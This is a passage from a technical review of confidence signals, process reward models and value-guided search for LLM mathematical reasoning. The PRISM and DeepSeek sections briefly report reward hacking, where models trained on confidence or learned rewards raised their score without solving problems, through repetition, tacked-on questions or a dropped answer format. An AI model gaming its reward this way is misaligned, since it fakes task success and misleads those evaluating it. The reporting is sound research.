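When the value is 0.7, the step that lowers the entropy is the better one, and a search that ranks by certainty keeps it. When the value is 0.3, the same rule keeps a step with value 0.1 and discards one with value 0.5. The entropies are identical in the two cases, so entropy can't be used to distinguish them. Ranking by certainty helps when the policy already favours the correct answer but hurts when it favours a wrong one, which is also when majority voting fails. In a mixture of these two kinds of problem, the assumption would hold only if the policy favoured the correct answer on more than 81% of them, so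 it probably fails on problems that are hard for the policy.

### Tests on sixteen models

Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues expect that whether the assumption holds depends on training. They prove that a model that matches its training text closely enough inherits the link in that text between reasoning and the answer that follows. Answers in general text may be wrong, so this link doesn't guarantee correctness. Fine-tuning on worked solutions with correct answers should link the reasoning to correct answers, and reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers should strengthen that link. They argue for these last two effects but don't derive them from the training objectives.

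To test this, they had sixteen open-weight models each write one solution per question. The questions came from GSM8K and SVAMP (arithmetic word problems), ARC (multiple-choice science questions), and the algebra problems in MATH. At regular checkpoints in each solution, they sampled 16 continuations and used the final answers to estimate the answer distribution. They then computed the correlation between the answer entropy and −log p* along each solution. A correlation near 1 means the model's certainty and the probability of the correct answer rise together. The table gives average correlations for nine of the models. Base models have only learned to predict text, while tuned versions have had further training to follow instructions.

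| Model | GSM8K | ARC | MATH algebra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | −0.32 | −0.03 | −0.39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, tuned | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| Gemma-2-9B, base | −0.30 | −0.10 | −0.62 |
| Gemma-2-9B, tuned | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.51 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, base | 0.68 | 0.34 | −0.10 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, tuned | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, base | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, tuned | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
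| DeepSeek-R1, distilled to 7B | 0.80 | 0.78 | −0.77 |

On GSM8K the correlation was positive for all nine post-trained models, between 0.35 and 0.87, and zero or negative for five of the seven base models. The two exceptions were both Qwen2.5 models, so a base model's uncertainty can sometimes be informative. Six models had both a base and a post-trained version, and the post-trained version had the higher correlation in 23 of the 24 comparisons across the four benchmarks.

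Tuned and base versions differ in many ways, so Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues ran a second experiment to isolate the effect of worked solutions. They fine-tuned the base version of Gemma-2-2B on the GSM8K training solutions and measured the correlation every 25 training steps. It started negative, rose steadily, and stayed positive at the later checkpoints. They also shuffled the tokens of each partial solution for 100 GSM8K questions. The correlation for tuned Qwen2.5-3B dropped from 0.74 to about zero, so the signal came from the content of the reasoning and not merely from its length.

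On MATH the correlation was negative for six of the seven base models and three of the nine post-trained ones. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues attribute this to problems that are too hard for small models, which fits the example above. That is a poor explanation for the distilled DeepSeek model, because *Guided by Gut* (Ghasemabadi, Mills and colleagues, 2026) lists 92.8% accuracy on 500 MATH problems for a 7B distilled DeepSeek-R1 model that could write up to 32,000 tokens. The correlation test stopped every solution at 600 tokens and counted all unreadable outputs as one extra answer. A model that reasons at length would often have been cut off before it finished, so the distilled model's correlation of −0.77 may largely reflect that limit. Models that write short solutions, such as the small and large Qwen2.5 models in the table, give better evidence for the effect of difficulty.

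These correlations support the assumption but don't test it directly, because a direct test would need the average gain at every step. They concern answer entropy, estimated from 16 rollouts per checkpoint, and don't show that token probabilities also track correctness.

### How confidence changes along a solution

In an appendix to *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) plot token entropy over the course of AIME 2024 solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-14B-Base. Entropy falls at a similar rate in correct and incorrect solutions, so the policy's next-token predictions become more confident whether or not the solution turns out to be correct. This is one figure for two models, neither of them a reasoning model, but it shows the problem with judging progress by token entropy.

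One transcript suggests how a failed solution can look confident. Qwen3-8B-Base had to find the smallest sphere that can hold any box with surface area 54 and volume 23. It wrote an identity for a² + b² + c², noted that it needed another approach, and then wrote the same identity again. It was still repeating itself at step 245. Such text would have low token entropy, like the repetitive responses selected by perplexity.

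Kim and colleagues also cut off failed solutions partway, added a phrase such as "Wait, is that correct?" and let the model continue. This recovered about 15% of the failures. Without the phrase, models that resumed from 90% of the way through almost never recovered. When prompted to look, the models could evidently find some of the errors they had continued past. Reasoning models also express doubt without prompting, but not very accurately. In four such models, an automated judge found that only 24% of the doubts without an obvious trigger came when the solution was on a wrong path.

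Zhao (2026), in *Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability*, tested how well Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's confidence at each step matched the accuracy of its final answers on 300 GSM8K problems. Confidence was the step's average token log-probability, converted to a value between 0 and 1. The expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy after sorting predictions into bins, rose from 0.186 at the first step to 0.312 at the eighth.

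This is weaker evidence than it seems. There were no labels for individual steps, so the comparison uses the final answer and doesn't show that the model misjudges its later steps. The chosen conversion also put every first-step confidence between 0.802 and 0.818. Overall accuracy was 63%, so the first-step error is just the gap between about 0.81 and 0.63. Only longer solutions have an eighth step, and longer solutions were somewhat less accurate. If confidence stayed near 0.81, as Zhao reports it roughly did, an eighth-step error of 0.312 means about half of those longer solutions were correct. The error may therefore rise because the problems are harder rather than because the steps come later. Zhao also describes the error as rising at every one of the eight steps, which would give a rank correlation of 1, but reports a correlation of 0.27 (p = 0.45).

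In a second, more informative experiment, Zhao sampled five completions after each step and computed the entropy of their final answers, which gives an entropy curve for each solution. The total drop in entropy had no significant relation to correctness (rank correlation −0.06). If anything, the drop was larger in wrong solutions, averaging 0.68 nats against 0.59 in correct ones, because some wrong solutions converged quickly on a wrong answer, as in the counterexample at the start of this section.

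The shape of the curve did predict correctness. When entropy never rose from one step to the next, apart from a tolerance of 0.01, 68.8% of solutions were correct, compared with 46.8% of the rest. Accuracy fell further with each additional rise:

| Times the answer entropy rose | GSM8K, 300 problems | GSM8K, all 1,319 problems | MATH, 500 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8% | 93.2% | 63.7% |
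| One | 50.8% | 86.4% | 43.4% |
| Two (two or more in the first column) | 28.6% | 72.3% | 24.2% |

The size of a rise made no difference. A rise probably marks a point where a new step conflicted with earlier ones, so the completions began to disagree. Mistral-7B-Instruct showed the same pattern, with 72.3% accuracy for solutions without a rise and 37.6% for those with one. But the two GSM8K runs must have differed in more than size, since overall accuracy was 63% in one and works out to about 90% in the other.

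This is consistent with the high correlations for tuned Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues compared moments within one solution, while Zhao compared solutions to different problems. A model can move towards the correct answer in most solutions, while the few that go wrong show an equally large drop.

The shape of the curve has drawbacks as a score for search. Of the solutions whose curve never rose, 31% were wrong. Measuring the curve took about 1,500 tokens per problem, while voting over three complete solutions took 831. Voting was also slightly more accurate, at 70.6% against 68.8%, when Zhao used each method to choose the same share of problems to answer.

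There is some evidence that ordinary token probabilities do better than this suggests. *Stabilizing Efficient Reasoning with Step-Level Advantage Selection* (April 2026) scored the steps of 8,000 MATH solutions by DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, both by average log-probability and with a 7B PRM. The two rankings agreed with an nDCG of 0.90, a measure that compares an ordering with the ideal one and gives the top places the most weight. That score can be less impressive than it sounds when most steps get high scores. If a PRM gives four steps a score of 1 and a fifth step 0.2, putting the five in random order gives an average nDCG of 0.94, and even the worst order gives 0.81. The result also measures agreement with another model's scores, which may share the policy's errors.

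*From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) helps explain why token probabilities can work for judging whole solutions but still be weak for judging single steps. It finds that probabilities differ only slightly between correct and incorrect mathematical solutions at any one point, but that the differences are consistent and add up over the full text. Using the whole solution substantially improved calibration. A search that discards partial solutions early can use only a small part of this accumulated difference.

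### Does reinforcement learning make models over-confident?

Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues expect reinforcement learning to tie certainty more closely to correctness, but several studies find that it also inflates confidence. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) tracked Qwen3-8B, with thinking mode off, during training with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). This common method samples a group of solutions to each problem and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Here the reward depended only on correctness. On AIME 2024, accuracy improved, but average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the model became excessively confident in wrong answers too.

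The variance of the confidence scores also fell, from 0.006 to about 0.001. This may matter more for search, because noise can more easily reverse the order of two candidates when their scores are closer together. Raising every score by the same amount would leave the ranking unchanged.

*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) also describes models trained on correctness rewards as systematically over-confident, and concludes that calibration has to be a separate training goal. A reward that checks only the answer is the same for a confident mistake and a hesitant one, so it gives the model no incentive to be less sure when it is wrong.

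However, *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) finds that reasoning models are better calibrated than ordinary ones when they state how sure they are, and that their calibration improves as they reason. Ordinary models also became better calibrated, on both datasets and all three measures, when they were given three examples of long, exploratory reasoning on trivia questions. Qwen3 was better calibrated with its thinking mode on than with it off. The benefit seems to come from writing out the reasoning, regardless of how the model was trained to do so.

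The two findings are compatible. The 2025 study mostly compares answers with and without long reasoning, while the GRPO experiment compares one model before and after training on a correctness reward. Long reasoning could improve calibration while the reward used to teach it makes calibration worse.

Long reasoning also makes the probability of the answer token less useful as a sign of correctness. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) planned to compare this probability with stated confidence, but the comparison failed. Once the reasoning contains a line such as "the answer should be C", the model gives C a very high probability whether or not it is right. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) had a similar problem with Google's Gemini 3 Flash and a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model, so on two of its benchmarks it interrupted the reasoning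 at 95% of its length and asked for a one-token answer.

Token confidence also tracks difficulty poorly across subjects. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) applied a DeepConf-style score, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, to an 8B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. On LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning tasks, the model was right 76% of the time with an average confidence of 0.67. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, it was right 6% of the time with an average confidence of 0.73. The rescaling is arbitrary, so 0.73 isn't a predicted accuracy, but confidence should still have been lower on the exam than on LegalBench. Using other measures doesn't resolve the problem, since three ways of estimating QwQ-32B's internal confidence on the same exam gave scores of 0.61, 0.70 and 0.82.

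### Guided by Gut: training confidence for search

If a correctness reward inflates confidence, a different reward might correct it. Two of the methods proposed in September 2026 do this for a model's overall confidence in its answer. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* trains a numerical confidence output directly and reports better accuracy and calibration in mathematics and code. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) addresses models that keep stating nearly the same confidence, which leaves reinforcement learning little variety to learn from. Its method fine-tunes the model to use a wider range before reinforcement learning, and it improved calibration across 16 benchmarks.

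Guided by Gut applies the idea to single steps and then searches with the result. The confidence of a step is its typical token probability, the exponential of its length-normalised log-probability. Ghasemabadi and colleagues trained two distilled DeepSeek-R1 models, with 1.5B and 7B parameters, on 817 mathematics problems using GRPO. For each solution they took a weighted average C of the confidence in its last steps, with later steps counting more, and gave the reward

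1 + C⁴ if the final answer is correct, and 1 − 10C⁴ if it is wrong.

When the model's confidence C is 0.95, a correct solution receives a reward of 1.81 and a wrong one −7.15. When C is 0.5, the rewards are 1.06 and 0.38. A mistake therefore lowers the reward much more when the model is confident.

The formula doesn't train the model to report accurate probabilities. If a solution has a chance q of being right, the expected reward is 1 + C⁴(11q − 10), which increases with C when q is above 10/11, or about 91%, and decreases when q is below that. The reward pushes confidence towards one extreme or the other, whereas a calibrated model would set C equal to q. This may be good enough for search, because only the ranking matters.

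The search then runs as follows, with a total of 32 paths:

1. Start 16 separate subtrees from the question.
2. In each subtree, sample two candidate next steps.
3. Score each candidate by its confidence plus half its novelty, which is the share of its tokens that haven't yet appeared in the reasoning.
4. Keep the better candidate in each subtree and repeat until it reaches an answer or a length limit.
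5. Choose among the finished answers by a vote weighted by confidence.

One wrongly scored step can spoil at most one of the 16 votes, because the subtrees never compete. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over four runs for the two methods that use many samples.

| Model and benchmark | One solution | Majority vote, 32 | Guided by Gut, 32 | Majority vote, 64 | Guided by Gut, 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
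| 1.5B, AIME 2024 | 26.8 | 52.2 | 58.9 | 57.8 | 61.7 |
| 1.5B, AIME 2025 | 21.4 | 34.4 | 37.5 | 36.7 | 42.2 |
| 7B, AIME 2024 | 48.1 | 72.2 | 71.7 | 75.5 | 76.7 |
| 7B, AIME 2025 | 38.6 | 51.1 | 52.5 | 50.0 | 51.7 |
| 7B, MATH500 | 92.8 | 96.1 | 96.3 | 96.1 | 96.5 |

With the search, the smaller model scored three to seven points higher than with majority voting. The larger one gained less than two points, which is less than one problem on AIME, and once did slightly worse. The search used about half as much memory for stored context as voting. Ghasemabadi and colleagues also state that the 1.5B model matches a 32B model's 66.9% on AIME 2024, but they use the best of the smaller model's four runs, 66.7%. Its average was 58.9%, and the 32B model wrote only one solution per problem.

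The training appears to account for part of the gain. On AIME 2024 with 32 paths, the 1.5B model scored 54.5% with no extra training, 54.9% after training on correctness alone and 58.9% with the full reward. Without the penalty for confident mistakes, it scored 54.0%. Average confidence in wrong solutions fell from 0.95 to 0.88, while confidence in correct ones barely changed, from 0.97 to 0.95. In the 7B model, the confidence gap between correct and wrong solutions started wider and grew from 0.14 to 0.25, though this helped the search little.

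Even after training, confidence isn't a check on correctness. In one published trace, a candidate step that correctly added 263 and 186 to get 449 had a confidence of 0.73, while a competing step that got 459 had 0.79. The model redid the sum a few steps later and recovered. Accuracy was also lower when the search relied more heavily on the score. With 32 paths in total, choosing among eight candidates per step instead of two reduced accuracy from 58.9% to 44.0%. But that change also left only four subtrees for the vote, so it's hard to tell how much of the drop came from poor selection and how much from lost diversity.

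The training used only mathematics, but its benefit may extend to other subjects. On LiveCodeBench's programming problems, a small search solved 20.1% with the trained 1.5B model and 16.5% with the untrained one. There is no figure for the trained model without search, so the improvement could come from the model writing better programs rather than from better selection among them. Ghasemabadi and colleagues' comparison with PRMs used a different model and skipped the confidence training, so it doesn't show how the trained signal compares with an external scorer.

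Guided by Gut avoids a second network during the search, but its training uses correct answers. It therefore saves mostly memory and computation at answer time, not labels, and the training must be repeated for each new policy. *Confidence-Aware Alignment Makes Reasoning LLMs More Reliable* (2026) makes a similar trade. It trains the model to prefer a correct low-confidence step to a more probable alternative, then searches a tree of reasoning using the adjusted confidence. This requires knowing which steps are correct, which the final answer alone does not show.

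### PRISM: what happens when confidence is the reward

Training without correct answers would remove this dependence. Several methods try this by rewarding a model only for confidence. In *PRISM*, Ghimire, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested how long that works. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on the MATH problems for 300 optimisation steps, about six passes through the data, with one of three rewards: low token entropy, high average log-probability or high self-certainty.

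Training on token entropy, log-probability or self-certainty raised accuracy sharply during the first pass and then made it collapse. Token entropy failed first and self-certainty last. Solutions grew longer as accuracy fell, because the models had learned to raise their confidence without solving the problem. The models trained on entropy or log-probability repeated themselves, and the one trained on self-certainty added new, unrelated questions after its solution. Self-certainty stayed high throughout, so someone without the correct answers would have had no warning.

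Ghimire and colleagues then tried GenPRM-7B, a PRM that writes a critique of each paragraph before judging it. When they used it alone as the reward, accuracy again fell while the reward kept rising, partly because the model stopped putting its final answer in the box that the marking program checks. Training on self-certainty had quickly produced that format. PRISM therefore combines the PRM score with self-certainty. For each solution, it measures how many standard deviations each of the two lies above or below the group average, then adds the results, with a weight on self-certainty. The table shows accuracy in percent after about six passes. The 7B model was trained on a harder set of problems.

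| Reward | 3B, GSM8K | 3B, MATH-500 | 7B, GSM8K | 7B, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 68.6 | 57.8 | 57.1 | 61.4 |
| Self-certainty | 1.1 | 12.4 | 46.6 | 69.8 |
| PRM | 74.6 | 62.0 | 51.4 | 58.0 |
| Both (PRISM) | 82.3 | 63.6 | 84.3 | 73.2 |
| Correct answers | 84.6 | 67.2 | 67.9 | 72.0 |

Under self-certainty, the 3B model collapsed almost completely, but the 7B model did not, and it improved on MATH-500. The combination was stable for both models and nearly matched or exceeded training on correct answers.

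These results show the risk of optimising confidence, but they apply only partly to search. Training changes the policy until it produces whatever earns the reward. Search can only choose among candidates that the unchanged policy writes, so it has far less scope to exploit a flawed score. Self-certainty can therefore improve a vote and still fail as a training goal.

Ghimire and colleagues also measured how well each score separates correct from wrong solutions on MATH-500, which is more directly relevant to search. Their effect size corresponds to the chance that a random correct solution scores higher than a random wrong one, so 0.5 means the score gives no information. Before any training, the effect size for self-certainty was 0.44 for Qwen2.5-3B, so wrong solutions were slightly more likely to have the higher score. For the PRM, it was 0.89 on the same model's solutions. These comparisons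 mix problems of different difficulty, whereas a search compares candidates for the same problem, so neither figure applies exactly to search. The effect size for self-certainty was 0.59 after training on self-certainty alone and 0.77 after PRISM training, which adds the PRM. Training with the PRM thus made self-certainty considerably more informative, though Ghimire and colleagues caution that errors the PRM can't detect may pass into the policy.

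## How external value models are trained and what they predict

An external value model learns from labelled examples to judge how good a partial solution is, without using the policy's confidence. It is usually a language model with a new output layer that produces a score between 0 and 1 instead of the next token. The score's meaning depends on how the steps were labelled. People can check each step, a program can run rollouts from the step and compare their final answers with the known answer, or another language model can judge the step.

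### Human step labels

Lightman and colleagues trained their 2023 PRM on PRM800K, a set of 800,000 human step labels. The labellers read solutions that a model fine-tuned from GPT-4 had written for MATH problems. They knew the correct final answer and marked each step positive, neutral or negative. Positive steps were correct and made progress towards the solution, while neutral steps were valid but didn't help much. In most of the data, the labellers stopped at the first negative step.

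Collecting the labels took a lot of work. Labellers first had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 test problems, and about a quarter of the 1.09 million labels collected went unused in training. To get more from each label, Lightman and colleagues mostly showed labellers solutions that the current PRM rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer. In a smaller experiment, where a large PRM supplied the labels instead of people, this kind of selection made the data about 2.6 times as efficient.

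A PRM trained on these labels predicts whether a person would accept each step. It processes the solution in one pass and makes a prediction after the last token of each step. Lightman and colleagues got the best results by counting neutral steps as positive. This removes most of the labels' information about progress, so the score estimates correctness rather than value.

### From labels to a score

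Most of these models learn by minimising the cross-entropy loss. For a label y, which is 1 or 0, and a predicted score r, the loss is

L = −[y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r)].

A score of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 if the label is 1 and 2.30 if it is 0, so confident mistakes are penalized heavily. Suppose many partial solutions are so similar that the network gives them all the same score r, and a fraction q of them have the label 1. Their average loss is lowest when r = q. The score therefore estimates how often the label is 1, whatever the label represents.

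### Labels from rollouts

*Math-Shepherd* (Peiyi Wang, Lei Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced the human labellers with rollouts. A 7B model generated eight rollouts from every step of about 440,000 solutions to GSM8K and MATH problems. The soft label for a step is the share of its rollouts that reach the known answer. The hard label is 1 if at least one does and 0 otherwise.

The two partial solutions A and B from the first section, with values of 0.2 and 0.6, show how noisy such labels are. With four rollouts from each, the possible labels are:

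| Correct rollouts | Soft label | Hard label | Chance for A | Chance for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 41.0% | 2.6% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 41.0% | 15.4% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1 | 15.4% | 34.6% |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1 | 2.6% | 34.6% |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.2% | 13.0% |

B's soft label has a standard error of 0.24, so a label of 0.25 or 1 would not be unusual. B's soft label is higher than A's 81% of the time, equal 14% of the time and lower 5% of the time. Hard labels are much worse at separating the two, because A and B get the same hard label 59% of the time. With eight rollouts, they get the same hard label 83% of the time, since A usually has at least one lucky success.

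Peiyi Wang and colleagues saw a similar effect when they labelled 160 GSM8K steps by hand. With four rollouts from a 70B model, the hard labels were 86% accurate. More rollouts made the hard labels less accurate by producing more false positives, while the soft labels kept getting closer to the human labels.

Random noise in the labels matters less than the table suggests, because the network averages over many similar partial solutions. But averaging doesn't remove the bias in hard labels. A network trained on soft labels learns the value V, while one trained on hard labels from N rollouts learns 1 − (1 − V)^N. With eight rollouts, values of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 become 0.57, 0.94 and 0.999. The order stays the same, but the scores of promising partial solutions are so close together that a small error can reverse their order. Peiyi Wang and colleagues found no substantial difference between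 the two kinds of label when the PRM chose among finished solutions, where small differences in score may matter less.

The model that writes the rollouts also biases the labels, because they measure a step's value for that model, which may not be the policy that the search uses. On hard problems, a weak model may fail in eight out of eight rollouts from a good step. *GenPRM* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses 128 rollouts per step on problems solved less than 10% of the time and 32 on those solved more than 90% of the time.

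The opposite error occurs when a rollout repairs a mistake. Suppose the false line 5x = 6x − 7 in the fraction problem lowers the value from 0.9 to 0.1. With eight rollouts, there is a 57% chance that at least one recovers and the hard label marks the false line as good. Zhao and colleagues instead divide the value after the step by the value before it, and label the step good only if the ratio is at least 0.8. Here the ratio is 0.11, so the label is negative. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) uses a language model to reread the rollout and relabel the step as incorrect if later reasoning fixed a flaw the step introduced.

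Such corrections make sense for finding mistakes, but they can remove information needed for search. If the policy recovers from one kind of mistake nine times out of ten and never from another, a value model should score the two very differently, but a correctness label marks both as wrong.

A model can also learn to predict how reliable its score is. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) trains a PRM to predict a mean μ and a concentration κ, where a larger κ indicates a more reliable mean. The final score is μ − 0.5σ, where σ = √(μ(1 − μ)/(κ + 1)). A step with μ = 0.80 and κ = 3 scores 0.70, below a step with μ = 0.75 and κ = 99, which scores 0.73. This penalty guards against selecting overestimated candidates, which tend to rank at the top of a long list.

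### A language model as judge

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) compared all three sources of labels while building Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-PRM. Their judge was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, prompted to check each step. They trained all the PRMs from the same 7B model and evaluated them on two tests.

One test was best-of-8 selection among solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, averaged over seven benchmarks. The other was ProcessBench, where a model must find the first wrong step in a solution or conclude that there is none. Its problems come from GSM8K, MATH and two harder sets, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of the accuracy on flawed solutions and the accuracy on flawless ones, so a model that accepts every solution scores zero.

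| Source of labels | Labelled solutions | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts (Math-Shepherd's data) | 440,000 | 64.3 | 28.9 |
| Rollouts (new data) | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Judge (same new data) | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

The PRM trained on human labels was the best at finding errors, even though it had the fewest labels. The ranking changed when the PRMs were used to choose answers, and the one trained on the new rollout labels did slightly better than the others. A majority vote over the same eight solutions scored 66.2%, and none of the four PRMs beat it, although a perfect selector would have scored 74.7%.

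Zhang and colleagues conclude that rollouts are a poor source of labels for a PRM because they measure future success instead of the correctness of the current step. That is a fair objection to using them for error detection, but future success is what a search needs to estimate. The detailed ProcessBench results fit their explanation. On GSM8K, the PRM trained on the new rollout labels had the highest F1 of the four PRMs. On OlympiadBench, it reported an error in 59% of the error-free solutions, compared with 3% for the PRM trained on the judge's labels. Many of the steps it flagged may have had a low value because the model writing the rollouts couldn't finish such hard problems. The PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's original data failed in the opposite way, missing or misplacing 93% of the errors on OlympiadBench, so low value can't explain all of these results.

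Qwen2.5-Math-PRM uses both automatic methods. Zhang and colleagues kept a solution only if the judge and the rollouts placed the first error at the same step. In their test on 860,000 solutions, about 40% passed this filter, and a PRM trained on those did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all the judge's labels. After filtering, hard labels also worked much better than soft ones. The resulting score is closer to correctness than to value, because a step that is valid but hard to continue from is likely to be filtered out.

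In tests by Peiyi Wang and colleagues, a PRM trained on labels from rollouts was better at choosing among solutions to MATH problems than one trained on PRM800K. They attribute this to their dataset being four times larger, and to PRM800K containing solutions by a GPT-4 model, while their policies were fine-tuned open-weight models that write differently. They also found that a small PRM choosing among a large policy's solutions did worse than majority voting. How well the PRM matches the policy can therefore matter as much as the quality of the labels.

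### Why long reasoning made this harder

These methods assume solutions with a modest number of clear steps. A reasoning model such as DeepSeek-R1 writes thousands of tokens, in which it tries an approach, abandons it and starts again. DeepSeek tried PRMs early in that project and gave them up. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives one reason: "it is challenging to explicitly define a fine-grain step in general reasoning". *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which includes a case study of the project, lists the others. It was hard to judge whether an intermediate step was correct, a learned process reward encouraged reward hacking, and the reward model would have needed its own retraining pipeline.

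Reward hacking, in which the policy learns to raise its score without solving the problem, is mainly a risk during training, as in the PRISM experiments. However, steps are hard to define and judge in both training and search.

DeepSeek also abandoned tree search, partly because the value model meant to guide it was hard to train. The R1 report explains elsewhere that value models are difficult to train in general because they have to predict the final reward from the text so far, often with only the final outcome to learn from.

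Labelling every step also takes a lot of compute. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) note in *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* that one response from a DeepSeek model typically has hundreds of the line breaks that earlier methods used to separate steps. A solution of 12,800 tokens, about the average for their smallest policy, might have 200 such steps. Labelling it with eight rollouts per step would take 1,600 rollouts averaging about 6,400 tokens each, or about 10 million tokens in total.

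The older data also contains little reasoning that follows a mistake. PRM800K's labellers mostly stopped at the first error, and Zhang and colleagues deleted everything after the first step from which all eight rollouts failed. This is a problem for a PRM that scores a reasoning model, which may spend much of its time finding and repairing its mistakes.

### Value-Guided Search

Wang and colleagues avoid the need for steps by labelling random points in the text. Their method works as follows:

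1. For each of about 50,000 mathematics problems with checkable answers, sample 14 solutions from four distilled DeepSeek-R1 models with 1.5B to 32B parameters.
2. Cut each solution at four random points.
3. From each cut, have the 1.5B model write one rollout. This gives 56 rollouts per problem.
4. Label each rollout as correct, incorrect or incomplete, where incomplete means that it ran into the length limit of 16,384 tokens.
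5. Train a 1.5B classifier to predict this label after every token of the rollout.
6. At answer time, have the policy write blocks of 4,096 tokens. Sample two next blocks for each surviving partial solution, score the text at the end of each block, and keep the best half.
7. Choose the final answer by a majority vote weighted by the classifier's scores.

If y is the text before the cut and z is a rollout of n tokens with the outcome κ, the training loss is

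L = −(1/n) Σ_h log p_κ(x, y, z_1 … z_h),

where x is the problem and p_κ is the probability that the classifier gives to the outcome κ after the first h tokens. The probability of the outcome "correct" is the estimated value. Every point along a rollout can serve as a training example, since the rest of the text is itself a random continuation from that point by the same model. One rollout therefore supplies thousands of examples, and four rollouts from a 12,800-token solution take roughly 25,000 tokens instead of 10 million.

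Each label comes from a single rollout, so it is noisier than an average over four or eight rollouts. The method relies on 2.5 million rollouts to average out the noise. Training the classifier took 24 hours on 128 Nvidia H100 chips.

The classifier always learns the value for the 1.5B model, even when a 32B model wrote the text before the cut. Wang and colleagues also removed the roughly 10% of problems where all 56 rollouts failed. Some were unanswerable, but others were just too hard for the small model, so the classifier could be too optimistic on similar problems. The paper describes cuts as more frequent early in a solution, but its formula makes the probability of a cut proportional to the square root of its position, which would put about 65% of the cuts in the second half.

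### How much the search itself added

Wang and colleagues tested the method on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME and HMMT, with 30 problems in each. The table shows accuracy in percent, with the 1.5B distilled model as the policy. Every method except the one in the first row had a budget of 256 generations per problem. The paper's abstract gives the budget for the 45.7% result as 64, but its results table gives 256.

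| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2024 | HMMT 2025 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One solution | 28.2 | 22.4 | 13.9 | 13.0 | 19.4 |
| Majority vote | 71.0 | 38.9 | 24.4 | 24.3 | 39.7 |
| Weighted vote, new value model | 69.6 | 45.1 | 29.1 | 28.9 | 43.2 |
| Search, new value model | 72.0 | 46.7 | 31.4 | 32.8 | 45.7 |
| Weighted vote, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 70.6 | 39.1 | 25.4 | 24.0 | 39.8 |
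| Search, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 71.1 | 38.9 | 26.7 | 24.2 | 40.2 |
| Weighted vote, Math-Shepherd 7B | 71.2 | 40.0 | 27.9 | 25.6 | 41.2 |
| Search, Math-Shepherd 7B | 70.6 | 41.9 | 30.0 | 23.9 | 41.6 |

Most of the improvement over a single solution comes from plain voting, which adds 20.3 points without any scorer. The value model adds another 6.0 points, 3.5 from weighting the final vote and only 2.5 from choosing between blocks during the search. Across 120 problems, 2.5 points equals three problems, and the standard deviations of the two averages are 1.0 and 1.4 points.

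There is other evidence that choosing blocks by value helps. When Wang and colleagues chose the blocks at random and kept the rest of the procedure the same, accuracy was lower at every budget. But when they returned the single highest-scoring answer instead of taking a weighted vote, the search no longer had a clear advantage. So the final vote accounts for more than half of the value model's contribution, and the search seems to depend on that vote.

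Searching with the off-the-shelf PRMs improved little on a plain vote. The gain was 0.5 points with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and 1.9 with the older Math-Shepherd PRM, although both have more than four times as many parameters as the new value model. Wang and colleagues suggest that long reasoning was out of distribution for these PRMs. The PRMs also had to score text at the end of arbitrary 4,096-token blocks, although they were trained on scores at the ends of short steps.

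This comparison doesn't show that value is a better training target than correctness, because the new model also learned from more suitable data, including rollouts by the policy it guides in the table. Wang and colleagues trained another 1.5B scorer on pairs of correct and incorrect full solutions from the same dataset. Search with this scorer reached 42.3%, more than with either older PRM, so the data appear to matter as well as the target.

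With larger policies, the gain shrinks. The scorer here is still the 1.5B value model:

| Policy | Generations | Majority vote | Search | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 256 | 39.7 | 45.7 | +6.0 |
| 7B | 128 | 50.5 | 56.4 | +5.9 |
| 14B | 64 | 59.6 | 61.0 | +1.4 |

With the 14B policy, search scored much lower than voting on AIME 2025 (59.6% against 67.0%), which is not visible in the average. Wang and colleagues think the larger model's reasoning may be out of distribution for a value model trained on rollouts by the 1.5B one, and they recommend training a new value model for stronger policies. The budget also falls from row to row, so policy size may not be the only cause. Wang and colleagues also note that the 14B policy with search matches a single solution by the full 671B DeepSeek-R1, which averages 60.8%, but plain voting comes within about a point of that.

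### What it costs to score a block

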